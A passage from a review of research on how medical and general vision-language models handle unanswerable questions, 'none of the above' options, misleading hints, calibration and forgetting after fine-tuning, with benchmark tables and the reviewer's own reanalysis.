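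On the unaltered questions, accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 47.0%. Fazla and colleagues describe the two MedGemma models as the worst calibrated overall. That holds when confidence is the probability of the chosen letter, where their ECEs were 55.9% and 53.1% and the next highest was 39.8%. But averaged over all eight measures, GPT-4.1-Mini's ECE (41.0%) fell between those of the larger MedGemma (31.8%) and the smaller one (51.8%). Low accuracy doesn't explain the smaller MedGemma's result, because three general models were less accurate and better calibrated. Its medical training might, but the test did not include Gemma 3, the general model closest to it.

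Altering the options changed accuracy as follows. In the last column, accuracy equals the share of questions on which the model chose NOTA, because NOTA is the only correct option after the replacement.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change with NOTA added | Change with answer replaced | Accuracy with answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 37.2% | −1.6 | −30.8 | 6.4% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 39.3% | −2.0 | −27.6 | 11.7% |
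| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | −2.4 | −27.5 | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | −1.5 | −32.7 | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.1% | −2.8 | −26.5 | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | −6.8 | −15.6 | 31.4% |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | −0.4 | −32.3 | 1.6% |
| Molmo-72B | 35.2% | −0.8 | −27.0 | 8.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 35.5% | −3.4 | −19.3 | 16.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | −2.5 | −26.0 | 13.0% |
| LLaVA-OV-8B | 42.8% | −4.9 | −25.0 | 17.8% |
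| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | −6.5 | −12.3 | 30.7% |

With at most five options, random guessing would pick NOTA at least 20% of the time. Ten of the twelve models picked it less than 20% of the time. The two exceptions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4.1-Mini, also lost the most accuracy when NOTA was a wrong option, so their better results come partly from a greater tendency to choose NOTA whether or not it is correct.

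The medical models did not clearly lose more accuracy than the general ones. MedGemma-4B lost 30.8 points, less than Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Molmo-7B, and MedGemma-27B lost about as much as Qwen2.5-VL-32B. But a model cannot lose more accuracy than it started with, which limits this comparison. MedGemma compares slightly less well in the final column, where the 4B version chose NOTA less often than four of the five general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two medical models, neither with a matched counterpart, are too few to support a conclusion from that difference.

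The uncertainty scores mostly did not reflect the change. For MedGemma-4B, none of the eight moved by more than 2.1 points, while accuracy fell by 30.8. Across all models and measures, mean uncertainty changed by between −33.8 and +11.8 points, so some models became much more confident as they became less accurate. Oddly, GPT-4.1-Mini's disagreement between samples rose by 22.1 points when the researchers added NOTA and kept the right answer, but by only 0.4 points when they removed the right answer.

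### Why the calibration error had to rise

ECE rose by as much as 38.7 points when no substantive option was correct, and it rose for every model and every measure. The increase follows almost entirely from the fact that accuracy fell while uncertainty stayed flat, so it adds little as a separate finding.

Let $\bar c$ be mean confidence and $a$ accuracy. When every bin is overconfident, ECE is simply $\bar c - a$. If that is true before and after the change, then

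$$\Delta\mathrm{ECE} = \Delta\bar c - \Delta a$$

If confidence does not change and accuracy falls by 30 points, ECE must rise by 30 points. If mean uncertainty rises by a few points, mean confidence $\bar c$ falls by the same amount, and the rise in ECE is smaller by that amount. This prediction can be checked against the reported figures, using disagreement between samples as the uncertainty measure.

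| Model | Change in accuracy | Change in uncertainty | Predicted rise in ECE | Reported rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −30.8 | +0.9 | 29.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −32.7 | −1.5 | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | −12.3 | +0.4 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −15.6 | +11.3 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

The prediction is within 2.5 points of the reported rise for eleven of the twelve models and 4.5 points too high for Qwen2-VL-7B. The calibration result is therefore not additional evidence of overconfidence beyond the other two results. In the last row, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's samples did start to disagree when the right answer was removed, and its calibration barely worsened.

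AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, got worse as accuracy collapsed, although it can stay the same or improve when accuracy falls. With the probability of the chosen letter as confidence, AUROC dropped below 0.5 for eight of the twelve models, including MedGemma-4B, where it went from 0.58 to 0.41. These models were typically less confident when they correctly chose NOTA than when they chose a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that discarded low-confidence answers would therefore tend to discard the correct NOTA answers first.

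Uncertainty on the original question was more informative. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the probability of the answer letter predicted which right answers would turn wrong, with an AUROC of 0.80 when NOTA was added and 0.65 when it replaced the answer. Fazla and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to find fragile answers, but they don't consider it reliable enough to flag individual ones. The model's uncertainty scores were also far better calibrated on MRI questions than on those about tissue slides. A hospital would need the scores more for tissue slides, because the model answered only 32.3% of the unaltered questions about them correctly, compared with 69.3% for MRI.

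### Other ways to word the way out

A model might treat an explicit offer to abstain differently from "None of the options is correct", which is a claim about the options. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) introduce MedQAbstain, a benchmark that removes the right answer from medical exam questions and adds the option "I abstain". The prompt presents the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The benchmark varies the difficulty of the distractors (the wrong options) and the kind of input, and it also has the model state its confidence. Models rarely abstained in any setting, even when the researchers hid the question. Poor medical knowledge can't explain that last result, because even an expert couldn't choose between four diagnoses without seeing the question.

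*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026), which presents the similarly named MedAbstain, reports a more hopeful result for text-only models. Offering an explicit abstention option raised model uncertainty and led to safer abstention, far more than adversarial changes to the question did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. The effect of the abstention option agrees with GPT-4.1-Mini's results when a NOTA option was added. The option itself makes some models less certain, whether or not the correct answer is still there.

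Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, used a third wording. They took 500 text-only questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", placed in a random position. The five models tested, none of which was a medical model, stated their confidence along with each answer.

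| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean stated confidence, before → after | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.81 → 0.69 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 0.91 → 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 0.90 → 0.87 | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 0.99 → 1.00 | 76.0% |

The fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, abstained least often, on 15.6% of questions. Its other figures are inconsistent because they include more confident errors than total errors.

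GPT-5 looks poor by abstention rate but fairly safe by stated confidence. It was the most accurate model on the original questions, and it chose the abstention option half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell the most. If a hospital system withheld every answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 or less, it would catch 77% of GPT-5's errors in this test and only 31% of GPT-4o's. The abstention rate doesn't reflect this difference because it is based only on the chosen letter.

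The wording may also have put models that could answer the original question at a disadvantage. An exam question still contains enough information after the right answer is deleted from the list, so "insufficient information" is strictly false, while "none of the options is correct" would have been true. A model that could work out the answer might therefore have been less likely to choose "insufficient information".

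### Missing answers, wrong images and noise

MM-UPD, a benchmark of general images by Miyai and colleagues (2024), includes three types of unsolvable multiple-choice question. In absent answer detection, the right answer is missing but the remaining options are of a suitable kind, as in the X-ray example. In incompatible answer set detection, the options have nothing to do with the question, as when a question about a lung disease offers four colours. In incompatible visual question detection, the question doesn't fit the image, as when a question about the kidneys comes with a picture of a knee. Researchers have also trained models on such questions, and the results are in the section on teaching models to abstain.

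A model can handle one kind of test and fail another. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 questions about everyday photographs. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions from detailed annotations, and human checkers deleted 45% of its drafts. Option E is always "none of the above", which is sometimes the correct answer. The best of 19 models, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, scored 73.5% on the full set, just ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 72.2%.

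The researchers then ran two harder versions in which E was always correct. In one, they deleted the correct option from every question whose answer had been A, B, C or D. In the other, they kept the questions and replaced every photograph with random noise.

| Model | Full set | Right answer deleted | Noise instead of a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.2% | 28.9% | 90.5% |
| Cambrian-8B | 55.6% | 60.7% | 82.3% |

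GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which had the highest score on the full set, chose E on 0.06% of the questions with a deleted answer, and several other models never chose it. Cambrian did best on these questions but had the lowest score on the full set. Its result may simply reflect a bias toward option E.

Whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose NOTA depended heavily on why no other option was correct. It almost always chose NOTA when there was nothing to see, but when given a real photograph and a few plausible but wrong descriptions of it, it usually chose one of the descriptions. A hospital that tested a model only on blank or corrupted scans would therefore overestimate how often it would choose NOTA for a good scan of a disease missing from the list.

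HumbleBench also reports scores for two fine-tuned models and their base models. R1-Onevision, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained further for reasoning, scored 5 points lower than Qwen2.5-VL on the full set and 7 points lower on noise. LLaVA-CoT, another reasoning model, scored 1.5 points higher than its base model on the full set. Because the scores changed in opposite directions and both models were trained for reasoning rather than a specialist field, these results support at most the conclusion that the choice of training data and method matters.

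### When "nothing abnormal" is the right answer

Radiologists often have to report that they see nothing wrong. This is a finding, not an abstention, but it poses a related difficulty for a specialist model trained mostly on examples of disease. Medical models sometimes do better than general ones at this task.

*RadImageNet-VQA* varied how often "no pathology seen" appeared as an option in multiple-choice questions about CT and MRI scans. When the option was always included rather than never, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 50.2% for MedGemma-4B and from 59.2% to 49.1% for Lingshu-7B, both medical models. Two general models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained 1.5 and 2.1 points. The paper concludes that medical models tend to assume that a disease is present.

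The results on their yes/no questions suggest the opposite. The table gives accuracy separately for questions about a disease the scan shows and questions about one it doesn't.

| Model | Disease present, right answer "yes" | Disease absent, right answer "no" | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B (general) | 86.7% | 33.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 69.2% | 47.4% | 58.3% |
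| GPT-5 (general) | 54.9% | 68.3% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 41.8% | 66.6% | 54.2% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 54.2% | 77.4% | 65.8% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 57.0% | 78.8% | 67.9% |

The medical models were better at rejecting an absent disease and generally worse at confirming a present one, so some of their success comes from answering "no" more often. That can't explain all of their success, because answering "no" more often should leave the mean of the two accuracies roughly unchanged. Four of the five medical models in the full comparison had means between 66% and 68%, above all seven general models. Lingshu-7B beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has the same architecture, by nearly 10 points. The wording of the question also affected the medical models less. Across five phrasings, accuracy on absent diseases ranged from 8% to 48% for InternVL3.5 and from 68% to 85% for MedGemma, although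 each phrasing came with different scans.

A model that readily answers "no" may lose accuracy when "no pathology seen" is added to the list because it chooses that option on scans that do show a disease. Ignoring the option on healthy scans would also lower accuracy, and total accuracy can't distinguish the two errors. Counting how often each model chose the option on healthy and on diseased scans would distinguish them. The absolute scores also call for some caution, since MedGemma scores 50.2% in this comparison but 36.8% in the main results on multiple-choice disease questions that always include the option.

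Models can also answer "nothing abnormal" out of habit. When the researchers asked whether each scan was abnormal, a model that always said "no" would have scored 28.1%, the share of scans that were normal. GPT-5 scored 27.5%. The researchers suspect that safety training has made it reluctant to report abnormalities.

*MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tests a more basic skill, noticing that an image doesn't belong. Each task shows four or nine medical images in a grid, and the model must find the odd one out, such as an upside-down scan or the wrong body part, or report that there is none. There was no odd image in 705 of the 1,880 tasks, and human experts got 95.7% of those right. MedGemma 1.5 4B got 64.1% right, ahead of all six proprietary models tested (13.6% to 26.3%) and at least six of the seven general open models. But medical training did not guarantee a high score,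 as Lingshu-7B got 43.8%, LLaVA-Med 17.5% and Fleming-8B, a medical reasoning model, 5.3%.

MedGemma's restraint made it miss more of the real outliers. It found only 44.6% of them, compared with 68.0% for GPT-4o. Its result also depended on the answer format. It scored 86.1% when it had to describe the odd image's location in its own words, but 23.6% when it had to pick from a list. On the multiple-choice version alone, it would have ranked among the worst models in the test.

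### Elimination or abstention

A "none of the above" (NOTA) score mixes medical knowledge with abstention. A model may choose NOTA because it recognises the disease, or can at least rule out every disease on the list, which takes medical knowledge. It may also choose NOTA because it is unsure, which is abstention in the sense that matters here.

To reach "none of the above" (NOTA) by elimination, a model must reject every diagnosis listed, which is hard even for a good model. If it correctly rejects each wrong diagnosis with probability $r$, and the rejections are independent, it rejects all $k$ of them with probability $r^k$. With $r = 0.8$ and three diagnoses, that probability is 0.51. The model could therefore miss about half of the NOTA answers because of ordinary errors in reading the scan, even if it always chooses NOTA after rejecting every diagnosis.

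The medical data give some idea of which process is at work. If models chose NOTA because they were unsure, they should choose it most on questions that they had originally got wrong. Fazla and colleagues report counts that make it possible to check. (The totals differ between models, so the shares are approximate.)

| Model | Chose NOTA where it was originally right | Chose NOTA where it was originally wrong |
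|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 39% | 13% |

Each model tended to choose "none of the above" (NOTA) on questions it had originally got right, especially those where its samples had agreed most. So a model seems to choose NOTA mainly when it can identify the disease but the disease isn't listed. When a model had originally been wrong, its most frequent wrong answer was still available, and it usually chose that again.

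This weakens NOTA as a measure of abstention, because a fine-tuned model could improve its score just by learning more medicine. Hiding the question or replacing the image with noise avoids the problem, since more knowledge doesn't help in those cases. But even with noise, a model may choose NOTA either because it can't tell what the image shows or because it has concluded that the image shows none of the listed options.

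Offering both "none of the above" (NOTA) and "I cannot tell from this image" would distinguish rejecting the listed answers from being unable to judge the image. The model should choose NOTA if the X-ray is sharp but the right answer has been deleted, and say that it cannot tell if the same X-ray is blurred beyond use.

NOTA is also a poor test of the theory that fine-tuning removes abstentions because they never appear as targets. Such training discourages written abstentions, but it doesn't consistently discourage choosing an option letter. A specialist model could therefore stop writing "I cannot tell" but choose NOTA as often as before. Conversely, MedGemma-27B gave more explicit refusals than any other model in the twelve-model test, some of them to questions with no NOTA option, but chose NOTA on only 11.7% of the questions where NOTA was right.

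## Tests with tempting wrong options and misleading hints

A model can miss the right answer on a list if something else on the page makes a wrong answer more attractive. In ordinary hospital work, a referral note may suggest the wrong diagnosis, or a form may list "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) next to "no pneumothorax".

### How researchers build the temptation

The simplest method is to include a plausible distractor, such as a disease that looks similar on a scan. MedQAbstain varies how difficult its distractors are. Plausibility matters. The plant model described earlier, for example, rejected another disease of the same crop less often than a random one.

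Other methods change the wording. The table uses an invented X-ray that shows fluid around the lungs and a heart of normal size.

| Temptation | Question | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Which finding is present? | Fluid; enlarged heart; rib fracture | Fluid |
| Negated option | Which finding is present? | Fluid; no fluid; enlarged heart | Fluid |
| Leading question | Does the scan show an enlarged heart? | Yes; no | No |
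| False caption | This is an image with an enlarged heart. Which finding is present? | Fluid; enlarged heart; rib fracture | Fluid |

*CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used negated options with chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection with a label for each finding. *Med-R²* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used leading questions about CT and MRI scans. Zhao and colleagues used software to create false captions for everyday images by putting a randomly chosen wrong option into a sentence such as "This is an image where the cat is looking to the right." They also placed the same false claim at the start of the model's own reasoning.

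### Negated findings on chest X-rays

The main test by Fang and colleagues has 235 questions, each asking which finding is present. The three options are the right finding, the same finding with "No" in front of it (such as "No consolidation"), and a different finding. The negated option is never a sensible answer, yet two models chose it about two thirds of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Chose negated option | Accuracy, step by step | Chose negated option, step by step |
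|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 31.5% | 65.1% | 43.0% | 51.9% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 51.9% | 44.7% | not reported | not reported |
| CheXagent (medical) | 37.9% | 3.0% | not reported | not reported |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 74.0% | 0% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 30.2% | 65.1% | 54.5% | 24.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (general) | 56.6% | 11.5% | not reported | not reported |
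| GPT-4o (general) | 62.6% | 10.6% | not reported | not reported |

Neither medical nor general models did consistently better on this test. The highest rates came from one medical and one general model, while LLaVA-Med, a medical model, never chose a negated option. The small sample does not explain the high rates, since MedGemma-4B chose the negated option 62.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 65.3% on 135,754 similar questions. MedGemma-4B also chose the negated option on 91.5% of the original 235 questions when it read "No evidence of" the finding instead of just "No".

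Prompting the models to reason step by step helped Qwen2.5-VL much more than MedGemma-4B. Qwen2.5-VL chose the negated option 57 times instead of 153, but it also chose the third option 50 times instead of 11, so its accuracy rose less than the drop in reversals would suggest. Some of those 50 answers may not be mistakes, because Fang and colleagues call the third option "another positive finding", which leaves unclear whether the scan shows that finding too.

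They also asked which finding is *absent*. LLaVA-Med chose the negated option 42 times out of 507, and step-by-step prompting raised this to 446. But the scoring expects "edema" (fluid in the lung tissue) and counts "No edema" as a contradiction, even though a person who picks it has read the scan correctly. The order of the options also mattered, since shuffling them cut MedGemma-4B's negated choices from 351 to 256. The results from this version are therefore much weaker evidence of a clinical error.

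### Accuracy with and without the negated option

To measure the effect of the negated option, Fang and colleagues rewrote 210 of the questions so that the options were the correct finding and two absent findings, all phrased positively.

| Model | Positive options only | With negated option | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 56.7% | 30.0% | −26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.2% | 30.0% | −16.2 |
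| MedGemma-27B | 61.0% | 51.0% | −10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 62.4% | +16.7 |

These totals give a minimum for how often a model chose a negated option on a question it answered correctly without one. MedGemma-4B got 91 of the 210 positive-only questions wrong and chose the negated option 139 times in the other version, so at least 48 of those choices were on questions it got right in the positive-only version. The minimum is 23 for Qwen2.5-VL and 13 for MedGemma-27B. The models' other choices of negated options may involve findings that they did not recognise in either version.

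GPT-4o may have improved because a model that dismisses the negated option has only two findings left to choose from, while the positive-only version has three. Guessing would then score 50% instead of 33%, a difference of 16.7 points, which happens to match GPT-4o's gain. Fang and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-4o may use the negated option to eliminate answers. The two versions also differ in their other distractors, so the changes in the table do not perfectly isolate the effect of the negated wording.

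Fang and colleagues also tested a repair that needs no training. If a model picks "No consolidation" when asked what is present, software changes the answer to "Consolidation". On the 235 questions, this raised MedGemma-4B to 96.6% and Qwen2.5-VL to 95.3%. Both scores are far above what the models achieved with positive options only, so the repair cannot be revealing knowledge the models already had. Much of its success comes from the test's design. The options always pair the right finding with its negation, so someone could identify the answer from that pair without seeing the X-ray.

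### Leading questions about CT and MRI scans

Ma and colleagues tested seven medical and seven general models with helpful, neutral and misleading versions of each task. In an organ-location task where the green area is the duodenum, the helpful question is whether the green area is the duodenum, and the misleading question is whether the blue area is. The neutral question is which colour area is the duodenum. The figures below are averages of the reported accuracies within each group.

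| Task | Models | Helpful | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating an organ | Medical | 67% | 55% | 48% |
| | General | 79% | 48% | 37% |
| Detecting an abnormality | Medical | 70% | 63% | 36% |
| | General | 75% | 63% | 29% |
| Recognising a lesion | Medical | 70% | 55% | 34% |
| | General | 77% | 56% | 44% |
| Choosing the box around a lesion | Medical | 52% | not used | 35% |
| | General | 35% | not used | 31% |

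Ma and colleagues describe the decline as especially noticeable in smaller or medical models, but the averages do not support that for medical models as a group. Between the helpful and misleading versions, general models lost 42 points on locating organs, while medical models lost 18. Medical models lost more on choosing a box, but general models already scored low on the helpful version of that task. The paper's example has three boxes, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time.

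The format may also exaggerate the effect of the misleading questions. When the answer is "yes" to the helpful version and "no" to the misleading one, a model that always says "yes" scores 100% and 0% without being misled. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, came close to this when asked which of two scans contained added noise, scoring 96.8% on the helpful version and 4.5% on the misleading one, a mean of 51%. On locating organs, the mean of the two versions was about 57% for medical models and 58% for general ones, so the groups differed mainly in how readily they said "yes". The neutral score is also not a reliable midpoint, because a lucky guess is less likely with a list of four colours than with a yes/no question.

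Some models did not follow the pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.4% on lesion recognition with both the helpful and the misleading wording, and GPT-4o detected abnormalities better with the misleading wording (51%) than with the helpful one (41%).

### Image pairs that models confuse

A paired test can prevent a model from earning credit by giving the same answer out of habit. *MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) pairs two images with the same question and the same two options, and each option is correct for one of the images. A model scores only if it answers correctly for both, so always choosing the same option would earn nothing, and random guessing would earn credit on 25% of pairs.

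In this test, the images make the wrong options tempting. The researchers looked for pairs of images that BiomedCLIP, a medical image encoder, represents as nearly identical (similarity of at least 0.9) but DINOv2, a general encoder trained on images alone, represents as clearly different (at most 0.75). GPT-4 wrote questions from the captions, and a radiologist revised the questions and rejected poor ones, leaving 176 pairs.

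Newer models have since overtaken those tested. LLaVA-Med got at best 1.1% of pairs right, compared with 9.1% for LLaVA and 29.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model tested. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on single questions was 49.7%, because it gave the same answer to both images in nearly every pair. A pair score below 25% therefore mostly means that changing the image did not change the answer, not that the model saw the difference and got it backwards. The researchers selected pairs that confuse one type of encoder, so the scores exaggerate how often such confusion occurs on ordinary scans.

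### False captions and the offer to abstain

Zhao and colleagues gave captions to the five reinforcement-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B described earlier. False captions lowered the models' accuracy, true captions raised it, and the empty caption "This is an image." hardly changed it. The changes in accuracy therefore came from what the captions claimed, not from the mere presence of added text.

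The researchers then asked whether the models failed only because they were unsure and had to choose an answer. They repeated the test with the "I'm not sure" option and told the models to use it when unsure. Accuracy tended to fall further, and the researchers concluded that misleading text steers the models toward wrong answers instead of merely making them uncertain. The table gives average changes across five benchmarks, in percentage points, and the share of questions on which each model abstained.

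| Model | False caption: accuracy | False caption: abstained | False start to reasoning: accuracy | False start to reasoning: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | −0.4 | 6.7% | −6.4 | 3.4% |
| Video-R1 | −0.9 | 8.0% | −4.7 | 3.4% |
| Vision-R1 | −1.7 | 0.3% | +1.1 | 0.7% |
| VLAA-Thinker | −3.6 | 5.3% | −0.4 | 4.2% |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | −2.1 | 9.9% | +0.1 | 8.4% |

The fall in accuracy only weakly supports that conclusion. If accuracy covers all questions, abstaining lowers it when the model would have answered correctly and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Wrongful abstention alone could therefore explain any fall no larger than the abstention rate. This was true of four of the five models when they were given false captions. Across all six kinds of prompt, accuracy fell in 25 of 30 combinations of model and prompt, and wrongful abstention could explain the whole fall in 18 of those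 25.

Abstention cannot account for the rest. When given a false start to its reasoning, SpaceR lost 6.4 points but abstained on only 3.4% of questions, so at least 3 points must come from changes among its other answers. The longer list of options might cause such changes. In the NOTA tests by Fazla and colleagues, adding one more option lowered models' scores by 0.4 to 6.8 points even though the right answer was still there. To check this, researchers could replace "I'm not sure" with an irrelevant fifth option and leave out the instruction. Some of the changes may also be noise, since they varied widely between benchmarks (VLAA-Thinker's 3.6-point fall has a standard deviation of 3.7).

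The models also made some use of their uncertainty. On ordinary questions with no misleading text, ViGoRL-Spatial abstained 8.1% of the time, but its accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. It scored at least 53% on every benchmark, so abstaining at random should have lowered its accuracy by more than 4 points. Unless its other answers happened to improve, it abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong.

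Token probabilities give better support for the conclusion that VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 were misled rather than unsure. An unsure model would spread its probability over the four options, leaving about 25% for the right one. Given a false start to their reasoning, both models gave the right letter a probability close to zero, while the entropy over the letters changed only moderately. False captions also lowered the probability of the right letter, though less drastically.

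Captions are usually true, so a model that is misled by one is not always being unreasonable. It is at fault when it trusts a caption that the image clearly contradicts. A model that treats captions as fairly reliable evidence should do better with true ones, do worse with false ones, and react less to either when a disclaimer follows. Zhao and colleagues observed all three effects. A careful reader who could not make out the image would also rely less on a true caption after a disclaimer, so this response need not indicate poor calibration, as Zhao and colleagues suggest it does.

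### What the tests measured about confidence

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Sepehri and colleagues report confidence scores. Fang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options on questions where the model had wrongly chosen the negated option and their rule could correct the error. On average, the log probability of the negated option exceeded that of the right one by 4.8 in MedGemma-4B and 4.1 in Qwen2.5-VL, which makes it roughly 120 and 60 times as probable. On similar questions that the models answered correctly, the difference was mostly near or below zero. Where it was near zero, the right option was barely more probable than its negation, so the gap between the two could be larger when the model was wrong than when it was right. Fang and colleagues did not report calibration error or AUROC, so it is unclear whether a confidence threshold would catch these errors.

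In a trial on 5,000 other chest X-ray questions, software replaced MedGemma-4B's answer when the model's confidence in it was below 0.8 and a second answer, based on structured information, had clearly higher confidence. This corrected 29 wrong answers, made 30 correct ones wrong, and left all 17 wrongly chosen negated options in place. Some of those 17 may have had low confidence but no second answer with clearly higher confidence.

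Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence on an ordinary question predicts whether its answer will stay the same when a false caption is added. Low entropy predicted unchanged answers with an AUROC between 0.49 for Vision-R1 and 0.71 for Video-R1, so for some models it was no better than chance. The probability of the correct letter was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73, but a hospital would have to know the correct answer to use it.

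### Tuned models and their parents

Three of the four studies compare some tuned models with the models they were tuned from. Fang and colleagues used LoRA to train MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 questions in the same format as the test. Both then scored 100% and never chose a negated option. The researchers note that the models may have learned only to avoid options that begin with "No" when the question asks what is present. MedGemma's final training loss was 0.000012, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.99999 for the desired answer. Such a low loss is typical of the overfitting that can produce overconfidence, but only a calibration test on harder images could show whether it did so here.

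Fine-tuning on the leading questions gave a less uniform result. When Ma and colleagues trained Hulu-Med, a medical model, on their own data, its accuracy at locating organs rose from 72.1% to 90.0% with helpful wording but stayed at 63% with misleading wording. The gap between the two tripled, from 9 to 27 points. On recognising lesions the gap shrank, as accuracy with misleading wording rose from 20.7% to 51.9%. (The table of results is labelled as the 7-billion-parameter model, but the scores before tuning match those of the 4-billion-parameter one.)

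Zhao and colleagues compared models that other teams had tuned for reasoning, with no training on the test's format. Each model drew a box around a described object after reading a sentence that pointed to the wrong side of the image. The hint reduced the overlap between the drawn and correct boxes by 6% for Qwen2.5-VL, the parent model. For its tuned versions, the reduction was 6% for VLAA-Thinker, 13% for Vision-R1, 39% for SpaceR and 52% for Video-R1. Tuning had the opposite effect in another family, where the reduction fell from 20% for InternVL3-8B to 2% for SenseNova-SI, a version tuned for spatial reasoning. Fine-tuning can make a model more or less susceptible to false hints, depending on how it is done.

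Training on a mix of true and false hints can reduce the problem. In their reinforcement-learning runs, Zhao and colleagues added a true or false caption, or a true or false start to the reasoning, to 40% of the training questions about counting and spatial relations. The resulting model was nearly as accurate with false captions as without them. It improved less when the false claim was already part of its own reasoning.

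## Forgetting: what a fine-tuned model still knows about its limits

A specialist model that no longer writes "I cannot tell from this image" may have lost the ability to recognise unanswerable questions, or it may still recognise them but not say so. If the ability survives, a short round of extra training or a small change to the weights might restore abstention. If fine-tuning has erased it, developers have to train it again, and the result may not generalise to unfamiliar questions.

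The missing abstentions look the same in both cases, so researchers study how fast abstention returns with more training. They also use probes, small classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether a question is answerable.

### How new training overwrites old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a model trains on new data. It happens because old and new tasks share weights. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new examples, $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on the old task, and $\eta$ the step size. A training step changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, so the old loss changes by about

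$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the gradients of the old and new losses point in similar directions, the model improves at both tasks. If they conflict, the old loss rises, and training doesn't correct it because the training set contains no old examples. Suppose a single weight $w$ has an old loss of $(w-1)^2$ and a new loss of $(w-3)^2$. Training on the new task alone moves $w$ from 1 to 3 and raises the old loss from 0 to 4. Training on an equal mix would settle at $w = 2$, with a loss of 1 on each task. Abstention conflicts directly with the new task because training on answered examples lowers the logits of abstention tokens that never appear as targets.

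Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of forgetting in vision-language models in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaVA on one set of labelled pictures, such as handwritten digits or small photographs, and tested it on others. At first, accuracy rose on the other sets too. With more training it fell, and the model began to reply with text from its fine-tuning set whatever the question was. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the visual features were unchanged and the damage was in how the rest of the model used them.

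Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, found stronger signs that such losses can be superficial. They trained models on five skills in turn, including counting and medical questions, and tracked performance on eight general benchmarks. Models lost some general ability while learning to count, then recovered part of it while learning the next skill, even though that training included no general examples. This suggests that learning to count had not deleted the part that came back.

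Their explanation is that narrow training biases the output towards the new task's answer format. After learning to count, a model gave number tokens a higher probability even when it was writing captions, and the size of this shift varied with the loss on the general benchmarks. The size of the loss also depended on which weights the researchers trained:

| Part of the model trained | Gain on the new skills | Change on general benchmarks |
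|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Image encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Attention projections only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Two of the three matrices in each feed-forward block | +30.5 | −2.1 |

The attention projections mainly control which earlier tokens the model uses. The third feed-forward matrix, which stays frozen in the last row, adds its output to the activations that determine the next token.

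A fine-tuned model that stops answering "I cannot tell" could be showing a format bias of the same sort. But Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy, not abstention, and training fewer weights does not add examples of abstention to the training data. A model with only its attention projections tuned could keep its general knowledge and still learn to answer every question.

### Whether LoRA forgets less

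Developers often choose LoRA hoping that a restricted update will preserve more of the original model. The evidence is mixed, and *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) notes that forgetting also occurs under LoRA.

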